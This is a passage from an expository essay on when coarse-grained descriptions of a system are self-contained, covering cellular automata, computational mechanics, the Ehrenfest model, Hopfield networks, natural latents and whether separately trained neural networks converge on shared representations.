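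Some of the valid descriptions are informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a closed description with three values, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The number of cars is conserved, so the count in each pair resembles the density of a gas.

The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0, is uninformative. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict everything it will do. But it never produces the sequence 01010. If a block of five cells gets the value 1 when it contains this sequence and 0 otherwise, all coarse values are 0 from the first coarse step onwards. The commuting rule holds exactly, but we learn from the coarse description only that 01010 never appears again. Many irreversible automata have such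 unreachable patterns.

Closure at every scale doesn't make a variable resistant to disturbance either. Rule 150 is a fixed point of this procedure, because it becomes rule 150 again if each pair of cells gets the value 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Yet flipping a single cell reverses its parity.

Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse descriptions. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse description with two values, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for cells with four values. They attribute this to the simplicity of the original rules. The table for blocks of four has 16,384 bits, but it is full of regularities because all of them follow from the eight bits that define an elementary rule. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Part of their evidence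 is a count of unreachable patterns, which guarantee only a trivial reduction like that of rule 110. They also tested randomly generated rules, requiring that equal numbers of patterns get the values 0 and 1, and simpler rules again had coarse descriptions more often.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for reductions between elementary rules to blocks of seven. Their algorithm abandons an assignment as soon as it violates the commuting rule, which made the search possible on a laptop. They found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six. Of these, 32 lead to rule 0 or its mirror image, rule 255, and 12 lead to rule 204, under which nothing ever changes. Twenty rules still had no reduction to another elementary rule, including the original 16. Song and Grochow presume that the other four need larger blocks,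 but those rules may instead need more than two coarse values, which this search did not allow. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block size.

*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a coarse-graining method that does not require exact closure and keeps the patterns that seem important. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, a glider is a small shape that travels diagonally. Coarse-graining in blocks of 3 × 3 cells could reduce it to a single moving cell. The method assigns values to blocks according to how often each pattern occurs, so it can summarise automata for which no exact coarse description is known. However, it does not guarantee that later coarse states can be predicted from the current one.

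## What does computational mechanics require of a closed level?

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse description only if the present coarse row determined the next one exactly. That test is too narrow for variables that change at random or have memory. Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, can handle both because it describes a process by what can be predicted from its whole past. Rosas and colleagues use it to define when one level of a system is self-contained.

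### Causal states and the ε-machine

A causal state is a set of pasts that all give the same prediction of the future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other.

Suppose a device repeatedly tosses a fair coin and prints either a single 0 or a pair of 1s. Its pasts fall into two causal states:

| Causal state | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 |
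|---|---|---|
| A: even number of 1s since the last 0 | probability 1/2, stays in A | probability 1/2, moves to B |
| B: odd number of 1s since the last 0 | impossible | certain, moves to A |

An observer who remembers only the last twenty symbols can't always tell which state the device is in. If all twenty are 1s, the run may have begun at any earlier point. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough, but a single bit that records the current causal state is.

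The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them with each symbol, as in the table. No coarser grouping of pasts predicts the future as well. The causal states form a Markov chain even if the process has unlimited memory, as this one does.

Despite their name, causal states depend only on conditional probabilities. Rosas and colleagues point out that these states predict the effects of interventions only if the observer sees the whole system. Otherwise, they are the best predictors available from the data.

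### Predicting the coarse future from the microscopic past

Let X be a microscopic process and Z a macrovariable computed from it. The ε-machine of Z groups pasts of Z according to what they predict about the future of Z. Rosas and colleagues define a second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which instead groups pasts of X according to what they predict about the future of Z.

The two machines can differ even when they have the same number of states. In the Ehrenfest model with four molecules, let Z indicate whether more than half of them are on the left. The υ-machine has five states, one for each possible number of molecules on the left, because each count gives a different prediction for future values of Z. The ε-machine, built only from past values of Z, also has five states. Four of them each correspond to a known count, from 1 to 4. In the fifth, the count could be either 0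 or 2, so a count of 0 can never be identified from past values of Z.

### Three kinds of closure

Z has informational closure if its own past carries as much information about its future as the microscopic past does:

I(past of Z; next L values of Z) = I(past of X; next L values of Z) for every L,

where I is mutual information. This is closure in the sense used so far. The majority variable fails the test. With a long record of answers, an observer's average uncertainty about the next answer is 0.63 bits, and with a view of the molecules it is 0.58.

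A closed variable may have memory, as the position of a pendulum does. The colour of a traffic light that repeats green, green, red, red is another such variable, because the last two colours determine all the later ones.

Causal closure means that the υ-machine and ε-machine of Z coincide, so that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Every microscopic difference that affects the future of Z then also appears in the past of Z.

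Computational closure compares the ε-machine of Z with the ε-machine of X. It holds if the microscopic causal state always determines the macroscopic one. The ε-machine of Z can then be obtained by merging states in the ε-machine of X. This is again a commuting rule, but for models instead of states. Coarse-graining the data and then building an ε-machine gives the same result as building an ε-machine from the original data and then merging its states.

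Many variables fail this condition, and some require a larger ε-machine than the full system does. Rosas and colleagues describe a Markov chain with three states, two of which lead to the same predictions, so its ε-machine has two causal states. They then merge a different pair of states, which gives a variable with two values. The longer this variable stays at the merged value, the more likely the chain is to be in one particular state of the pair, so each additional step changes the prediction and the variable has infinitely many causal states.

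### How the theorems relate them

Informational closure, which compares amounts of information, is equivalent to causal closure, which compares the structure of two machines. The past of X determines the past of Z, so the past of Z can never predict Z's future better than the past of X does. If it predicts equally well, it must contain every distinction that the υ-machine makes.

Both imply computational closure, provided that Z is a function of the present microstate alone. The converse is false. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state counterexample, which is equivalent to a hidden mechanism that tosses a fair coin at each step and a display that shows each result one step later. The displayed results are independent, so the display's ε-machine has a single state. Merging all the states of the microscopic machine gives the same single-state machine, so the display is computationally closed.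 But the hidden mechanism's state reveals the next result, which is one bit of information that the display's past does not provide, so the display is not informationally closed.

The condition that Z depends on the present microstate alone is necessary. Rosas and colleagues offer a counterexample to show this, a copy of a random process delayed by one step, but it appears to be mistaken. The microscopic past contains the copy's next value and the copy's own past does not, so the copy is not informationally closed. A valid counterexample is the length of the current run of heads in a series of coin tosses. It either grows by one or drops to zero, with equal probability whatever happened before, so it is informationally closed. But independent tosses have an ε-machine with only one state, and the run length needs many, which merging states cannot produce.

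The display also illustrates the difference between weak and strong lumpability. It behaves like a series of fair tosses only if the waiting result is fair and independent of the one shown. If someone sets up the device so that the first waiting result always matches the first one shown, the first step follows a different law from all later ones, so the display is only weakly lumpable. If a variable is strongly lumpable, knowing which microstate within a group the system is in never helps to predict the next group.

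Rosas and colleagues prove a general version of this result by applying lumpability to the causal states of X instead of its microstates. A weakly lumpable grouping of the causal states gives a computationally closed variable, and a strongly lumpable grouping gives an informationally closed one. Informational closure is therefore more robust. It mostly survives departures from the system's long-run distribution, which can destroy computational closure.

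The appendix to their paper states the assumptions:

- Time and the values of X are discrete.
- X is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. This excludes a gas on its way to equilibrium.
- For the results about strong lumpability, the causal states must be irreducible, so that the system can get from each one to every other, and aperiodic, so that it does not return to them only at multiples of some fixed interval.

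The last assumption, irreducibility, excludes some of the most important cases. A system with a conserved quantity that can take several values is not irreducible, because it can never get from a state with one value to a state with another. Conserved quantities are still informationally closed, because their past values determine their future ones exactly, but this follows from a separate calculation.

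### Systems with closed levels

Rosas and colleagues apply these definitions to several standard models besides the Ehrenfest model, including a random walk on a network made of communities. Suppose there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, all nodes are linked, and links within a community are 100 times as strong as links between communities. At each step, the walker follows a link chosen with probability proportional to its strength. It leaves its community with probability 70/970, or 7.2%, from any node in a 10-node community, and 60/1,960, or 3.1%, from any node in a 20-node community. The walker's exact node within a community doesn't affect its chance of moving to another community, so the community is a closed variable. Community size is a coarser closed variable, because both small communities give the same chance of moving to a large one, and all the large ones give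 the same chance of moving to a small one. The model therefore has three nested levels: node, community and community size.

The community is closed because every node in a community has the same total strength of links to each other community. The walker also stays in each community for a long time, but closure does not depend on this. If links between communities were as strong as those within them, the walker would change community on most steps, and the community would still be closed. In a real network the total link strengths would vary from node to node, so closure would not be exact. A separation of timescales would then help, because the walker, like a molecule in a metastable state, would visit most of a community before leaving it.

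The second case is a class of simulations used to study how refugees move between towns and camps. Each simulated person stays or leaves with a probability that depends on the location. If everyone at a location follows the same rule, the number of people at each location is closed, and a program can simulate these numbers without tracking individuals. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of locations instead of the number of people. The numbers would not be closed if, for example, families travelled together, because it would then matter which people were at each location.

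For the Ising model, Rosas and colleagues consider dynamics in which a randomly chosen spin flips with a probability that depends on how the flip would change the energy. They conclude that the total energy is closed, assuming that any rearrangement of the spins leaves it unchanged. A footnote gives the example of a system in which every spin interacts equally with every other. The assumption excludes the ordinary Ising model, in which only neighbours interact. In that model, the energy of a ring of eight spins depends only on the number of boundaries between up and down spins. A ring with one down spin and a ring with four down spins in a row both have two boundaries, and so the same energy, but a single flip can remove both boundaries only in the first ring.

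The assumption about rearrangement is still not quite enough. For example, four spins with total M might have energy −M² − 2M, where the second term represents an external magnetic field. The energy is 0 both when M = −2 and when M = 0. It can fall to −8 from M = −2 only if one particular spin flips, but from M = 0 it can do so if either of two spins flips, so the fall is twice as likely from M = 0. The result therefore needs a further condition that makes the energy determine M up to its sign, such as the absence of an external field.

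Magnetization has the same limitation. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) reports that magnetization fully describes the dynamics when all spins interact equally, but that the ordinary Ising model needs additional variables, which its method learns with a neural network. Magnetization is the most relevant quantity at the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, so a variable can rank first under the renormalization group without being closed.

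The last case is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections and tends to settle into the stored pattern most like its starting state. Its overlap with a pattern is the average, over all neurons, of the neuron's state multiplied by its value in the pattern. This is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated state. With the standard connection strengths, the input to neuron j is

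hⱼ = Σ (value of neuron j in the pattern) × (overlap with the pattern), summed over the stored patterns.

The probabilities for the next state therefore depend on the present state only through the overlaps, so the overlaps are closed. In a network of 400 neurons with three stored patterns, one can track three numbers instead of the full state, which has 2^400 possible values.

This calculation includes a connection from each neuron to itself. Hopfield networks usually leave these connections out, as does *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025). Without them, each neuron's input also depends on its own state, with a weight equal to the number of patterns divided by the number of neurons. For 24 patterns and 400 neurons this weight is 0.06, so closure is only approximate, although it improves as the network grows.

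### Closed levels from symmetry

Rosas's 2025 paper extends the symmetry argument for the Ehrenfest count to other systems. If a group of operations leaves the dynamics unchanged, merging the microstates that these operations turn into each other gives an informationally closed variable. Each smaller group within it gives another closed variable with more detail. In the Ehrenfest model, for instance, one could paint half the molecules red and allow relabelling only among molecules of the same colour. The numbers of red and unpainted molecules on the left would then be jointly closed.

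Symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for closure. In a three-state Markov chain, merging two states gives a closed variable whenever both have the same probability of moving to the third, even if swapping them would change the dynamics.

Rosas tested the idea on a simulated Hopfield network that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, 24 patterns in all. Symmetry gives one level that records only which letter the network resembles, and others that also record details such as whether the letter is mirrored. These variables predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Random groupings are a weak baseline, so the result supports the theory but does not show that symmetry finds better variables than other methods.

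### Constants, noise and copies

Closure alone is easy to achieve. A constant is closed because there is nothing to predict. A part of the system that is pure noise, independent from one moment to the next, is closed because neither its own past nor the microscopic past helps to predict it. The full microstate is closed because its own past is the microscopic past. If a system contains two identical copies of a process, each copy may count as a separate closed variable.

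Rosas and colleagues call every closed level emergent, but McKenzie reserves the word for novel properties, meaning those the parts of a system lack. He writes that nobody has established whether the other characteristics people associate with emergence are necessary or sufficient for novelty. Noise is a good reason to doubt that closure is sufficient for it.

Rosas and colleagues remove some of these cases by comparing ε-machines instead of variables. All coarse-grainings of a system form a lattice, an ordering from finest to coarsest in which any two have a finest common coarsening and a coarsest common refinement. The informationally closed coarse-grainings form a smaller lattice within it. Replacing each closed variable with its ε-machine gives a third lattice, in which variables with the same machine count as one.

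A constant and pure noise both have a machine with a single state, so they sit together at the top, and Rosas and colleagues classify them as computationally trivial. Identical copies also merge. The full microstate remains at the bottom. The colour of the traffic light has the same four-state machine as the mechanism inside it, so they also count as the same computation. A conserved quantity is trivial if it can take only one value. Otherwise its machine has a separate state for each value, with no transitions between them.

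This filter is useful, but it does not rank the levels that remain. In the random walk, node, community and community size all remain. The method also removes variables that may matter. For example, the outcomes of a fair lottery have a trivial machine because each draw is independent of the last, but people care about them a lot.

### The cost of finding closed levels

Knowing a closed level can greatly reduce computation. Suppose an observer receives noisy measurements of where each of 50 molecules in the Ehrenfest model is, and wants to keep exact probabilities for every arrangement. Rosas calculates that a single update would take about 40,000 years on a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second. Keeping probabilities only for the number of molecules on the left reduces this to a few femtoseconds, but loses some accuracy because it uses only the total of the measurements.

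Finding the level in the first place is much harder. The 16 microstates of the four-molecule model can be grouped in more than 10 billion ways, so trying every grouping is infeasible for larger models. Practical algorithms avoid this search. One starts from a grouping of interest and splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to some other group, until no such group is left. For the majority variable, it starts with counts 0, 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. It separates 3 from 4, and it separates 2 from 0 and 1 because only 2 can lead to a majority in one step. Then it separates 0 from 1, because only 1 can lead to 2 in one step. The result is the full count, which adds the least detail needed to make the majority variable strongly lumpable.

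These algorithms need the transition probabilities, and for systems with memory they must run on the causal states, which means estimating the ε-machine first. Rosas and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to applying their theory to data from large systems. In 2025 Rosas still called designing efficient methods a key challenge. Some algorithms look for groupings that are only nearly lumpable, which is necessary with noisy data. They can settle on trivial solutions such as pure noise, so researchers have proposed gradual search procedures to prevent this.

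### Approximate closure in brain recordings

A natural measure of how far a variable is from closure is the information that the microscopic past adds to the variable's own past. Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*, call it dynamical dependence:

H(next value of Z | past of Z) − H(next value of Z | past of Z and past of X),

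where H is the remaining uncertainty. It is zero for a closed variable and about 0.05 bits per step for the majority variable. They note that a system may have no perfectly closed variable with a given number of dimensions, or none at all apart from trivial ones, so they search for variables with the lowest dependence. An exact solution is usually out of reach, and numerical searches often stop at a variable that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

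In simulations of a five-region brain with varying connection strength and noise, the variables the method found were closest to closure when either the connections or the noise dominated, and furthest from it when the two were balanced. This makes sense at the noisy extreme, where the regions hardly affect each other and each one is nearly closed by itself.

*Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* (Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same method to human data. It used electrical recordings from the scalps of 14 people, first awake and then under one of three anaesthetics: propofol (four people), xenon (five) or ketamine (five). The researchers reconstructed the activity of 46 brain regions and treated it as the microscopic level. They searched only for sets of two to nine weighted sums of these 46 signals, running 100 searches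 for each set size, person and condition. "Closed" here therefore means closed relative to the 46 estimated signals, not relative to the neurons.

Under propofol and xenon, which left people with almost nothing to report afterwards, the best variables were closer to closure than in the same people awake. Under ketamine, which produced dream-like experiences, they were further from closure than when awake. The evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the test treated each person's 100 searches as independent observations, so running more searches would shrink the p-values without adding any people. When the researchers compared the drugs' effects using one result per person, only xenon and ketamine differed reliably from each other.

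The paper also warns against treating closeness to closure as a sign of organisation, since a perfectly closed variable might look almost like white noise. The trivial case from the theory is therefore a problem in practice too. To look for organisation separately, the researchers checked how often different searches found the same variable. Many searches did so when people were awake, but under propofol and xenon the searches agreed less often and found many different variables almost equally close to closure.

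## When several descriptions are closed, what decides between them?

In the anaesthesia recordings, many variables were almost equally close to closure, so closure alone was not enough to choose between them. The same problem arises in the Ehrenfest model, where we can work it out exactly.

### One molecule or all of them

Suppose one of the n molecules carries a label. At each step, it has a 1/n chance of being picked to switch chambers, wherever the other molecules are. Its location is therefore strongly lumpable and so closed, just as the number of molecules on the left is.

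Write s = +1 if the labelled molecule is on the left and s = −1 if it is on the right. Its expected value after one step is

(1 − 1/n)s + (1/n)(−s) = (1 − 2/n)s,

so the correlation between the molecule's present location and its location t steps later is (1 − 2/n)^t.

The number on the left differs from n/2 by half the sum of all the molecules' values, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, so its expected deviation shrinks by the same factor at each step. Its correlation with its value t steps later is therefore also (1 − 2/n)^t. With 100 molecules, both correlations fall to 37% after about 50 steps.

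The number on the left within any chosen group of molecules is also closed and relaxes to its average at the same rate, and 100 molecules form about 10^30 such groups. An algorithm that searches for slow modes may therefore return one molecule's location or an arbitrary mixture of these variables instead of the total count on the left.

Both descriptions follow from symmetries of the dynamics, so symmetry does not decide between them either. Relabelling the molecules leaves the dynamics unchanged, and if we merge the microstates that relabelling connects, only the count remains. Moving any molecule except the labelled one to the opposite chamber also leaves the dynamics unchanged, and if we merge the microstates that these moves connect, only the labelled molecule's location remains.

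Something similar happens in real air. The concentration of a perfume and the probability distribution for the position of a single perfume molecule both obey the diffusion equation, with the same diffusion coefficient. In still air, both descriptions are approximately closed over distances much longer than a molecule travels between collisions. Yet almost everyone studying perfume in a room would track the concentration.

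### What the observer wants to predict

Shalizi and Moore start with an observer, who chooses the observables according to what is interesting and what the instruments can measure. The dynamics then determines the causal states, which are the coarsest states that predict those observables as well as their whole history does. Shalizi and Moore still reject the view that macrovariables merely reflect ignorance, since an ice cube melts regardless of what anyone knows about it.

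The causal states may match the original observables, as they do for the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. In other cases, the observables leave out information needed for prediction. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, but someone who also measures its present magnetization no longer needs that history.

The observables can also contain too much detail. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, but their two ends are interchangeable. An instrument that recorded this direction as an arrow would record one of two opposite arrows at random, so merging them loses nothing. The causal states also depend on the time between observations. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, each measurement is useless for predicting the next, so all histories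 belong to a single causal state.

Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions," so the choice between closed descriptions depends on what the observer is measuring. In the Ehrenfest model, someone with a pressure gauge in the left chamber should use the number of molecules there, someone with a detector for the labelled molecule should use its location, and someone with both instruments needs both variables.

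This decides between closed descriptions, but only by leaving the choice to the observer. It does not explain why so many different observers find the same few variables useful. Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that they can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, while the direction of the rods is useful only in liquid crystals. They also ask why so many good macrovariables are totals over the parts of a system. They suspect that totals over nearly independent parts behave more regularly as the system grows, which makes them easier to measure.

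### Predictive efficiency

Shalizi and Moore also propose comparing levels using the ratio of the information a variable contains about its own future to the information needed to specify its present value. They call one closed description emergent relative to another if it coarse-grains the other and has a higher ratio.

Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, so that only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over one millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, so 28.9 bits are predictive and the ratio of predictive to total bits is 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of them are predictive over a nanosecond. The comparison understates the difference because it uses a much longer time step for the energy. Over one nanosecond, the ratio for the energy would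 be almost 1, and over one millisecond, the ratio for the microstate would be almost 0.

We can calculate the same ratio for the Ehrenfest model at equilibrium, with one move as the time step:

| Variable | 4 molecules | 100 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the left | 1.25 of 2.03 bits (0.62) | 3.38 of 4.37 bits (0.77) |
| Location of one molecule | 0.19 of 1 bit (0.19) | 0.92 of 1 bit (0.92) |
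| Microstate | 2 of 4 bits (0.50) | 93.4 of 100 bits (0.93) |

The count has the highest ratio with four molecules but the lowest with 100. With 100 molecules, each step moves only one of them, so almost all of the arrangement carries over to the next step. But the count always rises or falls by one, and near an even split the two are about equally likely, so knowing the current count leaves almost one bit of uncertainty about the next.

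Longer time steps do not generally favor the count over the single molecule. In the variant where every molecule jumps independently, the count and the single molecule are equally correlated with their own futures. When that correlation is weak, they also have about the same number of predictive bits, but the count takes more bits to specify.

Argon gives a different result because collisions scramble its microstate within nanoseconds. The ratio helps explain why we describe a chaotic gas by its energy, but it isn't a general reason to prefer collective variables to individual ones.

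### Natural latents

A thermometer gives the same reading almost anywhere in a gas at equilibrium, whereas only one molecule can reveal the location of the labelled molecule. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, build a theory on this kind of redundancy. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Suppose the observations consist of two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

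- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty. Either part alone reveals Λ.

Any two variables that satisfy both conditions contain the same information. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has one possible value. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value once Λ is known, which means Λ determines Λ′. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other.

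An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Most pairs of variables have no such function, so approximate natural latents matter more. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy fails by at most ε₂ bits for each part, then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch predicts whether heads or tails was more common in the first with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, most of which comes from coins that are nearly fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

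In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, "determines" means that the remaining uncertainty about a value is close to zero, so being able to guess the value almost every time is not enough. If we can guess it correctly 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases it is equally likely to be any of 2^1000 possibilities, the remaining uncertainty is still about 10 bits.

A weaker definition doesn't require the latent to be a function of the observations, so the latent can contain irrelevant noise, such as added random digits. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists approximately, a noise-free one exists too, with errors at most about nine times as large. One step of the proof was invalid. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gave a new, computer-checked proof with a factor of 1,771 for the sum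 of the errors. Follow-up work reduced this factor to 96 and showed that the best possible factor is at least 1.948. With a factor of 96, a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a noise-free one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits. That is almost no guarantee for a one-bit latent, but it could be useful for a latent with thousands of bits.

The natural latent depends on how we divide the system into parts. If we take the parts of the Ehrenfest model to be its microstates at two moments far apart, the natural latent is the parity of the count, because the two microstates share no other information. If the moments are close together, neither the count nor the labelled molecule's location satisfies mediation. For example, even when we know the count, we can still infer from the earlier microstate which molecules are probably on the left later.

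Dividing the molecules into groups gives a result closer to ordinary practice. Suppose each of two million molecules is on the left with the same unknown probability p, and we divide them into two groups of a million. Given p, the groups are independent, and the share on the left in either group gives p to within about 0.05 percentage points. A suitably rounded value of p is therefore approximately a natural latent, and the total count is nearly equivalent to it. The labelled molecule is in only one group, so the other group gives almost no information about its location.

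This is a good reason to prefer the count, but it applies only when p is uncertain. If we already know the gas is at equilibrium, p is one half, the groups are already independent, and the natural latent is a constant.

### Causal strength

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed comparing levels by how strongly their present states determine their next ones. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a variable's present value and its value one step later, calculated as if an experimenter had set the present value to each possibility equally often. It is high if each value leads reliably to one result and different values lead to different results. Hoel uses the term causal emergence for cases where a coarse description has more effective information than the microstate.

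In the Ehrenfest model, setting the labelled molecule's location or the microstate to each value equally often reproduces the equilibrium distribution, so the effective information of each equals its predictive information in the table. Setting the count to each value equally often puts it near its extremes more often than at equilibrium. Its next value is most predictable there, so its effective information is higher than its predictive information, at 1.47 bits with four molecules and 5.92 bits with 100.

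The microstate has the most effective information in both cases, so there is no causal emergence, although the count has more than the single molecule. Dividing each figure by its largest possible value gives a different ranking:

| Share of the maximum | 4 molecules | 100 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the left | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Location of one molecule | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Microstate | 0.50 | 0.93 |

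The result therefore depends on whether one counts bits or shares, and on the imagined experiment. With 100 molecules, the experimenter would empty the left chamber in one trial out of 101, whereas at equilibrium the chamber is empty with probability 2^−100.

In a 2025 revision of the theory, Hoel treats the scales of a system as slices of one larger object and calculates what each adds to the causal account, rather than looking for a single best scale as before. This suits systems such as computers, which people can usefully describe at the level of circuits, machine code or programs. It is less clear how it would help here, since neither the count nor the single molecule can be calculated from the other, so they are not a finer and a coarser version of the same description.

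Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's dynamical independence criterion does not use the imagined experiment. It requires a variable's dynamical dependence, the quantity the anaesthesia researchers minimised, to be zero. Every closed variable meets this requirement, so the criterion accepts both the count and the labelled molecule's location without ranking them.

### Do natural variables need an observer?

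The choices so far depended on a question, a time step, a division into parts or an imagined experiment. Wentworth nevertheless expects most capable minds to end up with much the same variables, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most details but keeps the information needed for prediction.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so babies must already have a small set of candidate meanings, largely the same as those of the adults around them. They also give a reason to expect natural latents to be among these candidates. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains everything two parts of the world have in common, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to use it. It is also the largest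 summary available from either part alone, which makes it useful to a mind that cannot rely on any single observation.

The main theorem on natural latents concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, a condition called mediation. If Alice's latent is also natural, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it (redundancy), then Bob's latent must determine it too, however different his concepts are. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent. Both satisfy mediation, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's latent is a function of each.

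The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, and different divisions can give different results. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. We can tell which side from the position of either one, so this information is redundant. If we instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, we can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the information is no longer redundant. Physical interactions are mostly local, which is some reason to divide the world by place, but physicists also routinely use midpoints and distances.

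The theorem also does not imply that translation is easy. Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, calculating hers from his could take longer than the age of the universe, just as decrypting a message without the key can.

An earlier essay by Wentworth, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, makes a stronger claim about the world. It defines redundant information as what survives when we discard the value of one part of a system, draw a new value from that part's probability distribution given all the other parts, and repeat this with other parts. In a spinning gear, for example, the speed of rotation survives because it can be determined from any small patch of metal, while the vibrations of individual atoms are lost.

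Redundant information can last a long time under this procedure, but not forever. If n people measure a stick, each round of redrawing shifts their average by roughly the typical error of one measurement divided by √n. With a million measurements, 10,000 rounds move the average by only about a tenth of a single measurement's typical error, but a few million rounds erase the information about the original length. The essay's theorems therefore concern infinitely large systems, in which such information never disappears.

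The essay concludes that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. It calls this claim "basically proven" but concedes that the argument does not yet cover how many dimensions the summary has. The label "basically proven" was premature because the summary's small size is the central part of the claim. The error bounds in *Natural Latents* are an improvement because they apply to finite systems, but they do not show that natural latents are common or small.

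*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds share concepts mainly because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept of blue. If a system has unlimited memory, it can store the right action for every situation, so it needs no summaries.

Goals also help decide between descriptions. In one of the essay's examples, two programs that must be short play a game on a 6 × 6 board of black and white squares. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the rim white and the centre black. The first will probably develop concepts for the two halves, and the second for the rim and the centre, although they see the same board in the same way. The essay warns that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the claim that identical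 minds have identical concepts.

In a reply, Wentworth accepts that the minds must share an environment, but not the other restrictions. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. He agrees that it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals or limits failed to converge, provided their goals required general abilities. He expects each environment to contain a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents use different parts of the set, and highly capable ones can learn any part of it when they need to. An agent could do without natural abstractions, but it might need exponentially more computation or data.

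Another commenter suggests letting both programs play on the same board. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so the first has a reason to learn about the rim and the centre. This works only because the second program's goal has become part of the first one's environment.

Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis easier to test, because it rules out a continuous range of equally good concepts. But a discrete set can still be enormous. In the Ehrenfest model with n = 100, the closed counts for different groups of molecules form a discrete set with about 10^30 members. Two observers could each understand any of these variables as soon as someone pointed it out, and still never track the same one. The hypothesis is more plausible for variables that observers can all find by looking at different parts of the system, such as p in the example with two million molecules.

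### Do separately trained AI models agree?

Researchers can test the hypothesis by training two neural networks separately and comparing the results. Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs of agreement. Networks contain structures that seem to represent human concepts, researchers can often merge separate networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Huh and colleagues call the idea behind this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

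Ziyin and Chuang explain a 2025 proof that this convergence can be perfect in deep linear networks, a simple type in which each layer only adds up weighted copies of its inputs. Suppose two such networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps based on random samples of data. Every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation, even if the networks have different widths and depths and learn from different data.

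The proof supports convergence, but not quite the kind that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Most solutions that perform equally well on the training task do not have matching representations. The networks agree because gradient descent leads to the special solutions that do. This fits the argument in *Abstractions are not Natural* that shared concepts come from similarities between the systems, since the shared training method is essential here. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the agreement can fail.

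Because the two networks' representations match only up to a rotation, which preserves distances, the same inputs are similar in both networks, but the individual variables can differ. In the Ehrenfest model with two molecules, one observer could record the two locations s₁ and s₂. Another could record (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which gives the count, and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which gives the difference between the locations. The two records are the same up to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, but only the second has the count as one of its variables.

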